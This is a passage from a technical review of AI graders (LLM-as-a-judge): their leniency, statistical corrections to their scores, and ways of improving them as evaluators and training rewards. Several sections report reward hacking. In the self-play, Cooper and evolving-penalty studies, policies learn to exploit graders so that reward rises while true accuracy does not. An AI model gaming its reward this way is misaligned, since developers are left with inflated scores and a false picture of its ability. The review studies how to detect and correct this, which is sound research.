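*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) tested a better grader, which did reduce the number of expert labels needed. The test used R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations with AI agents, of which experts had marked 52.5% as risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 65.5%, so it was too strict by 13 percentage points. With 100 expert labels, PPI++ corrected this offset and gave an estimate as precise as one from 143 labels without a grader. Estimating the grader's error separately for five kinds of application, such as finance and programming,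 raised that equivalent from 143 labels to 157. The grader's uncorrected score had a much narrower interval, but that interval was centered on the wrong value and almost never contained the true one.

The method can also fail badly if the grader's scores are on an unsuitable scale. In a preference benchmark with 100 labels, *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that plain PPI had about 350 times the mean squared error of an estimate from the labels alone. Using the same labels to convert the raw scores into probabilities first greatly improved the results. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that PPI++ helps only marginally when graders' preferences correlate weakly with people's. In such cases, it reports, it is better to learn which comparisons the grader tends to agree with people on and rely on the grader mainly for those.

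Very small calibration sets make the intervals unreliable. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels for the usual formulas and a resampling method below that. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) found that choosing λ from the data made the estimated uncertainty too small when there were 40 or fewer labels. Arawjo adjusts the choice of λ to counter this, but still will not report results from fewer than 15 labels.

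Scores need correction even when the grader agrees closely with experts. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests on uncorrected grades often found differences that did not exist, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect." This is probably because a consistent grader has little random noise, so even a slight bias toward one system looks statistically significant. In one demonstration with a real grader, a procedure that included several graders, a held-out validation set and two human raters still produced a convincing but false result.

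### Reusing one model's calibration on another

Labeling outputs from every new model is costly, so developers may want to calibrate a grader once and reuse the result. This doesn't work with plain PPI when the models differ in quality. In the first worked example, the grader overstates the stronger model's score by 3.9 points. Subtracting 3.9 from the weaker model's reported 87.6% gives 83.7%, well above the true 60%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 60% even if the error rates come from the stronger model, because it doesn't assume that both models have the same share of good outputs. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

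It does assume that the grader has the same error rates on both models. If it accepts t<sub>A</sub> of model A's good outputs and f<sub>A</sub> of its bad ones, but the developer uses the rates from model B, the error in A's corrected score is

[g × (t<sub>A</sub> − t<sub>B</sub>) + (1 − g) × (f<sub>A</sub> − f<sub>B</sub>)] ÷ J<sub>B</sub>.

This formula comes from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). Dividing by J magnifies any difference in how the grader treats the two models. Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler proves that PPI++ with a borrowed calibration is unbiased only if its weight is 1 ÷ J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

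Fiedler tested this on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. AI graders read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without seeing the final answer, and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead when Mistral Large was the grader.

| Method | Labels used | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
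|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's calibration for both | about 240 | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | about 480 | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | about 240 | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | about 480 | +14.2 points | +9.0 to +19.5 |

Applying Qwen's calibration to Gemma made the error much larger and still gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction. The grader, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. PPI++ got the direction right with the same number of labels, but both of its intervals were above the true value. When the grader is this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the labeled questions, and Gemma's lead may have been larger on those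 than on the rest.

Gemma's low J may partly reflect how Fiedler defined a correct solution. Fiedler counted a solution as correct if its answer matched the answer key, so a grader made an error if it rejected a correct answer reached through bad reasoning.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be due to chance. In biology, this check clearly showed that the models should not share a calibration. In mathematics it did not, because the interval for the difference in J included zero. But the borrowed calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost level, and the interval around that estimate again excluded the true value. The check also requires labels for both models, which removes much of the reduction in labeling that sharing a calibration provides.

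### Why a corrected average does not make verdicts or rewards safe

In the worked example, the correction shows that only about 600 of 1,000 outputs are good, although the grader passed 876. It can't identify which 300 of those 876 are bad, so a release gate would still let them through. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that uses labeled examples to learn where a grader tends to be wrong, then adjusts individual verdicts. The method raised verdict accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average, but it can correct only errors that follow a pattern in the information it receives.

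Correcting rewards is harder than correcting scores. The natural formula replaces each pass-or-fail reward r with (r − f) ÷ J, which is correct on average if the error rates are. But this only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO cancels both changes. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the existing methods therefore apply their corrections after GRPO calculates the advantages. One of them, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), estimates a single pair of error rates from a small calibration set. On a programming benchmark, it raised one small model's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% and another's from 8.6% to 8.7%. The gains on mathematics were larger, up to 6.7 points.

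These methods assume that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one of them failed when the answer key contained the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates. Nobody had tested either method against errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

A statistical correction can also overstate accuracy after training if it uses grader error rates measured beforehand. In Zhou's self-play experiment, accuracy stayed near 20% while the grader accepted more and more answers. With the error rates measured at the start, the Rogan–Gladen correction would estimate accuracy at about 23% before training and about 94% after it. Experts would have had to label some of the policy's new answers to discover that it had not improved.

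## Tests of changes to the grader itself

A statistical correction can fix an average score, but it doesn't change the lenient verdicts behind it. A developer has to improve those verdicts to stop bad outputs at a release gate or give a policy better rewards. In tests on fixed outputs, fine-tuning a grader on human marks worked best. Strict instructions sometimes made graders much too harsh, and panels often did no better than their best member. Most of the tests measured agreement with people rather than false accepts and false rejects. Apart from the answer-first grader described earlier, few of the changed graders have been used as a training reward.

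### Stricter instructions

Telling a grader to be strict is easy, but the size of the effect is hard to predict. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested such an instruction on code from two university exams, one in computer vision (570 students, 35 points) and one in machine learning (1,038 students, about 65 points). Two people had marked every submission, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points in the vision exam and 5.13 in the machine learning exam.

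The graders received the question, the rubric and a reference solution. The strict prompt also described the grader as a harsh teaching assistant, told it to give faulty or incomplete work the lowest defensible score, and forbade partial credit for code that did not run correctly. On the vision exam, 14 of 17 open models had an average error of at least 8 points with the strict prompt. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave almost every student zero. The leading commercial models became less accurate but remained usable. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 points to 4.43, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 3.54 to 5.17.

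The two rules about withholding credit caused the damage, not the harsh tone. When the prompt kept the rules but called the assistant fair, Mistral Small's average error was still 25 points. Prompts that asked for "rigorous" or "exacting" marking without those rules each pushed only 2 of 13 models past the 8-point mark.

One possible reason is that the ban on partial credit contradicted the rubric, which awarded it. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the scripts given a zero had an explanation that listed partial credit. But this conflict can't fully explain the underscoring, because removing the rubric's breakdown of marks made it worse.

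On the machine learning exam, the same strict prompt made ten open models less accurate and seven more accurate. Fifteen of the 17 had been too lenient on this exam with the neutral prompt, so the extra strictness canceled some of their leniency. GPT-5.4 marked too low on the vision exam. A lenient prompt cut its average error there from 4.69 points to 2.69, but raised its error on the machine learning exam from 4.30 to 8.30. A developer therefore needs human marks from the exam being graded to know whether an instruction will help.

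The reference solution also affected leniency. A cheap Gemini model marked the vision exam 1.78 points too low with the solution and 3.30 points too high without it. All these results are for fixed scripts without a pass mark, so they show changes in the offset, not how many bad scripts would pass.

### The rating scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, ranging from sentence similarity to open-ended questions. Raters could give fractional scores on every scale. The table compares the students' average scores with the models'. Agreement is an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one group scores uniformly higher.

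| Scale | Human–AI agreement | Average gap, as a share of the scale | Reliability of the human average | Reliability of the AI average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but only by a small margin and not on every benchmark. The 0–100 scale did best on sentence similarity, and the 0–10 scale on MT-Bench's open-ended questions.

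The weak result for the 0–10 scale may be partly due to the students. The models agreed with one another slightly more on that scale than on the others, but reliability among the six male students fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale. Reliability among the six female students barely changed.

Changing the scale can also change a grader's judgment. On MT-Bench, a model's scores on the three scales, converted to a common range, had an average agreement of only 0.74, and the figure for Mistral 7B was 0.48. A developer who measures a half-point offset on a 0–5 scale therefore can't assume it will be one point on a 0–10 scale. The study used fixed items, and neither of its measures indicates whether scores rose or fell, so it doesn't show whether a 0–5 scale makes graders less lenient.

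### Panels and shared errors

A panel of three AI graders did about as well as its best member in a test on chatbot replies to users with psychosis. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), four chatbots answered 16 messages based on published case descriptions. Two people and the three AI graders judged each reply on seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether it validated a delusion. Agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model, 0.56 for Kimi K2 and 0.74 for the three graders' majority vote.

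The panel did much worse on one question than its overall figure suggests. Its kappa was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished a delusion. Clinicians helped write the questions, but the two human raters had no clinical training. The study reports only kappa, which doesn't show whether the panel was lenient.

A majority vote corrects one grader's mistake only if most of the others avoid it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with four graders of two very different kinds. Three were inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The fourth was Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer, without an explanation.

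One study took the classifier Jev's 12 most confident wrong answers from each of seven sets of human ratings. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with about 50% expected from each model's usual error rate on similar items. When a classifier from Perplexity replaced Jev, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. A panel's median rating was never reliably more accurate than the ratings of its most accurate member.

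Some of these shared errors may be debatable human ratings. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items those people disagreed on. The graders also all tended to be stricter than people, not more lenient. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores on average. In a set of essays by language learners, 36% of people's ratings were at the top two levels, compared with no more than about 4% for Jev or any of the language models.

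Another weakness of averaging scores is that a single lenient grader raises the result. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), three models scored 3,000 chatbot messages from conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Keeman and Keeman compared the models' scores for 173 of the messages with a psychologist's ratings. On how well the chatbot handled a crisis, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the messages 1.89 points higher than the psychologist did, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them slightly lower than the psychologist, but the average of all three models was still 0.26 points higher than the psychologist's. These figures come from only about 11 messages.

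The graders differed in the same way on the full set. Gemini rated 9.7% of the responses to a crisis as failures, compared with 26.7% for GPT-5.4-mini and 30.8% for Claude. In one conversation, a user had the means of self-harm at hand, and the chatbot offered warmth but no emergency help. Gemini gave the response full marks for handling the crisis. The response passed because the panel's average was above 3 and only scores below 2.5 counted as failures.

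Keeman and Keeman also report that Gemini scored its own messages almost a point higher than the other two graders did. Most of that gap is general leniency, since Gemini scored the whole set about 0.7 points higher than the others did. A minority veto would limit the influence of one lenient grader, but it can't catch an error that every grader makes.

### Training on corrected labels

Fine-tuning on human marks removed most of the errors in the exam study. Habibullah and colleagues trained five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on about 3,900 marked answers from the two exams. They then tested the models on other students' scripts:

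| Exam | Average error before | Average error after | Average difference between two human markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 5.54 | 1.87 | 2.83 |
| Machine learning | 7.95 | 3.41 | 5.19 |

The comparison with human markers slightly favors the models, because averaging two people's marks removes some of their individual error. A fairer test compared each model with one marker at a time. In nine of ten cases, the models still disagreed with people less than people disagreed with each other.

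Before training, the models' offsets ranged from 5.9 points too strict to 9.5 points too lenient. Afterward, all five were lenient by 0.2 to 0.9 points. The strict prompt that had made the original models much less accurate changed the trained models' average error by at most 0.32 points.

The training also seems to have made the graders better at telling stronger students from weaker ones, whereas OS-Shepherd's training mainly made its graders stricter. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly all the vision students similar marks, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. After training, the standard deviation was close to the human markers' 8.0. But the full benefit depended on having marks from the same exam. Models trained on only one of the exams reduced their average error on the other by about a third.

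Keeman and Keeman had too few human ratings to train on, so they corrected AI labels instead. For each criterion, they combined the three graders' scores, giving more weight to the graders that seemed most trustworthy given the psychologist's ratings. On empathy, for example, Claude counted for 60%, GPT-5.4-mini for 25% and Gemini for 15%. They then fine-tuned an open Gemma model, which they named aipsy-judge, to reproduce the combined scores.

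The false-accept rate, measured against those scores, fell from 78% to 51%. The effect on false rejects is unclear. Aipsy-judge also caught 92% of cases in which a user was in crisis, and the published rates imply false alarms on about 3% of the other messages. Agreement fell slightly on the safety of advice (from 0.36 to 0.33) and on appropriate boundaries with the user (from 0.78 to 0.74).

An earlier version had been too harsh on both of these criteria. Failures were rare, so Keeman and Keeman included each one three times in the training data. Because 92% of the failures involved advice or boundaries, the model learned to mark those criteria down indiscriminately. Repeating only the other kinds of failure largely fixed this.

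The standard behind aipsy-judge depends heavily on one psychologist, who also helped design the scoring scheme. The combined scores are deliberately stricter than the psychologist's own ratings on advice and boundaries, where the psychologist admitted to being lenient. The weights might have been different with another psychologist.

The test also used the same 3,000 messages that the training examples came from, so the improvement may be smaller on new conversations. Weighting the graders cannot correct an error that all three share. In the self-harm case, the psychologist gave the chatbot 0 for empathy, but even the closest AI grader gave it 4.

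### Training against misleading features

Other training targets a specific cause of error. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which tests whether irrelevant features change a grader's choice between two answers. It covers 12 features, including length, confident wording and invented citations. For most of them, the researchers add the feature to the worse answer and count how often the grader switches to it from the better one.

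This happened in 26.9% of cases with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Zhou and colleagues then trained the model on pairs in which the worse answer had one of these features, which lowered the rate to 10.8%. The same training without the special pairs lowered it only to 20.7%. Accuracy on unaltered pairs hardly changed, from 71.8% before training to 72.1% after.

The grader may have learned to distrust the features instead of ignoring them. After training, it chose correctly on 77.4% of the altered pairs, more than on the unaltered ones. Because the added features usually appear in the worse answer in both the training data and the test, a grader could score well by treating citations or confident wording as signs of a bad answer. Such a grader would falsely reject good answers with the same features. Adding the features to the better answers would show whether this had happened. The benchmark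 also tests only choices between answers in fixed pairs, which can't reveal an offset.

### Escalating uncertain cases

A grader can report its confidence, decide only the cases where that confidence is above a threshold, and leave the rest to a stronger model or a person. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) proved that this approach can guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people on the cases the grader decides.

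The developer sets the threshold on a calibration set. Suppose the goal is for the grader to disagree with people on at most 20% of the cases it decides. At one threshold, it decides 300 calibration cases and disagrees with people on 45 of them (15%). The true rate of disagreement is below about 19% with 95% confidence, so the threshold meets the goal. If the grader had decided only 40 cases and disagreed on 6, the observed rate would also be 15%, but the true rate could be as high as 28%. The developer would then need more labels or a threshold that produced fewer disagreements.

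Jung and colleagues applied the method to part of Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people. Their system ran cheap models such as Mistral 7B first and used stronger ones only when necessary. It guaranteed over 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of cases.

The guarantee holds only if the new cases resemble the calibration set. Training breaks this condition because the policy's answers change. In the self-play experiment, the model accepted more and more of its own wrong answers, so a threshold set at the start could have become far too permissive. A developer who calibrates the grader on one model and then uses it to grade a stronger one takes a similar risk.

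A guarantee of overall agreement can also be useless for a release gate, because a grader that confidently passes everything can meet it when most outputs are good. To limit false accepts, the developer would have to make the same calculation using only outputs that experts had marked as failing. This requires many more labels when bad outputs are rare.

Escalation also saves little work if the grader's confidence doesn't predict its accuracy. On the learners' essays, Jev's confident answers were no more accurate than its unsure ones. In such cases, few confidence thresholds would meet the target, and people would have to grade nearly everything.

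Passing uncertain cases to another AI grader adds little accuracy when the two share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this with Jev and the three inexpensive language models. The combination was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single grader, even when they used the test data to choose the threshold for passing cases on. But it matched the best language model for less than half the cost on seven of nine sets. All these tests used fixed outputs.

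### Corrected rewards and graders that change during training

Some remedies are designed for training, so researchers have tested them as rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* adjusts the policy's updates for the grader's estimated error rates without changing the verdicts. Grading errors weaken the reward signal but not the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the correction is meant to restore the balance between the two.

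With artificial errors at known rates, the correction recovered the lost accuracy. One small model, Llama 3.2 1B, did better than with error-free rewards, so the benefit may not come only from undoing the errors. In the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by σ, the correction amounts to dividing each advantage by J. On average, this is equivalent to weakening the penalty by the same factor, so training with a weaker penalty would be a useful comparison and could also help explain the gains with real reward models.

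Another approach is to update the grader as the policy changes. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and a reward model together. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 reached 58%, then fell below 52% around step 120, while the training reward rose to nearly 1. With the updated model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. Updating prevented the drop but barely raised peak accuracy, so stopping the fixed-model run early might have worked almost as well.

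*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a study of clinical counseling and creative writing, found that retraining a reward model on the behaviors the policy had learned to exploit did not prevent reward hacking. The reward model's accuracy on its own test set also barely changed, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%. Updating a grader may be easier in mathematics because a program can check which answers are right.

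A method called Dynalize worked better in the same study. It keeps the reward model but adds separate penalties for exploits as they appear in the policy's answers. Training could then continue longer and produced better responses. The method can't prevent an exploit from starting, because it has to find the behavior in the answers before it can add a penalty.

With rubric graders, a developer can change the criteria instead of the model. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of answers during training and adds criteria for errors or good qualities that the rubric missed. This addresses the problem in the medical training runs, where correctly applied rubrics rewarded long answers with more false claims. Policies trained this way scored up to 8 points higher than those trained on fixed, human-written rubrics. Two of the three benchmarks used, AlpacaEval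 and Arena-Hard, also rely on AI graders, so some of the gain could reflect AI preferences.

*RARE* (2026) replaces any criterion on which every answer in a group gets full marks. GPT-5.4 writes a new criterion based on differences between the answers, and the grader scores the group again. The new criterion has the same maximum score, so the weights in the rubric don't change. This restores a training signal, but it doesn't make the grader less lenient. If the grader had wrongly given every answer full marks, the policy would lose a criterion that it still needed to learn.

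Updating a grader can also hide the problem the update was meant to solve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the policy and the grader can settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to notice. It also reports that a model's self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable grader without human preference data. A developer who updates the grader therefore still needs people to label some of the policy's latest answers.
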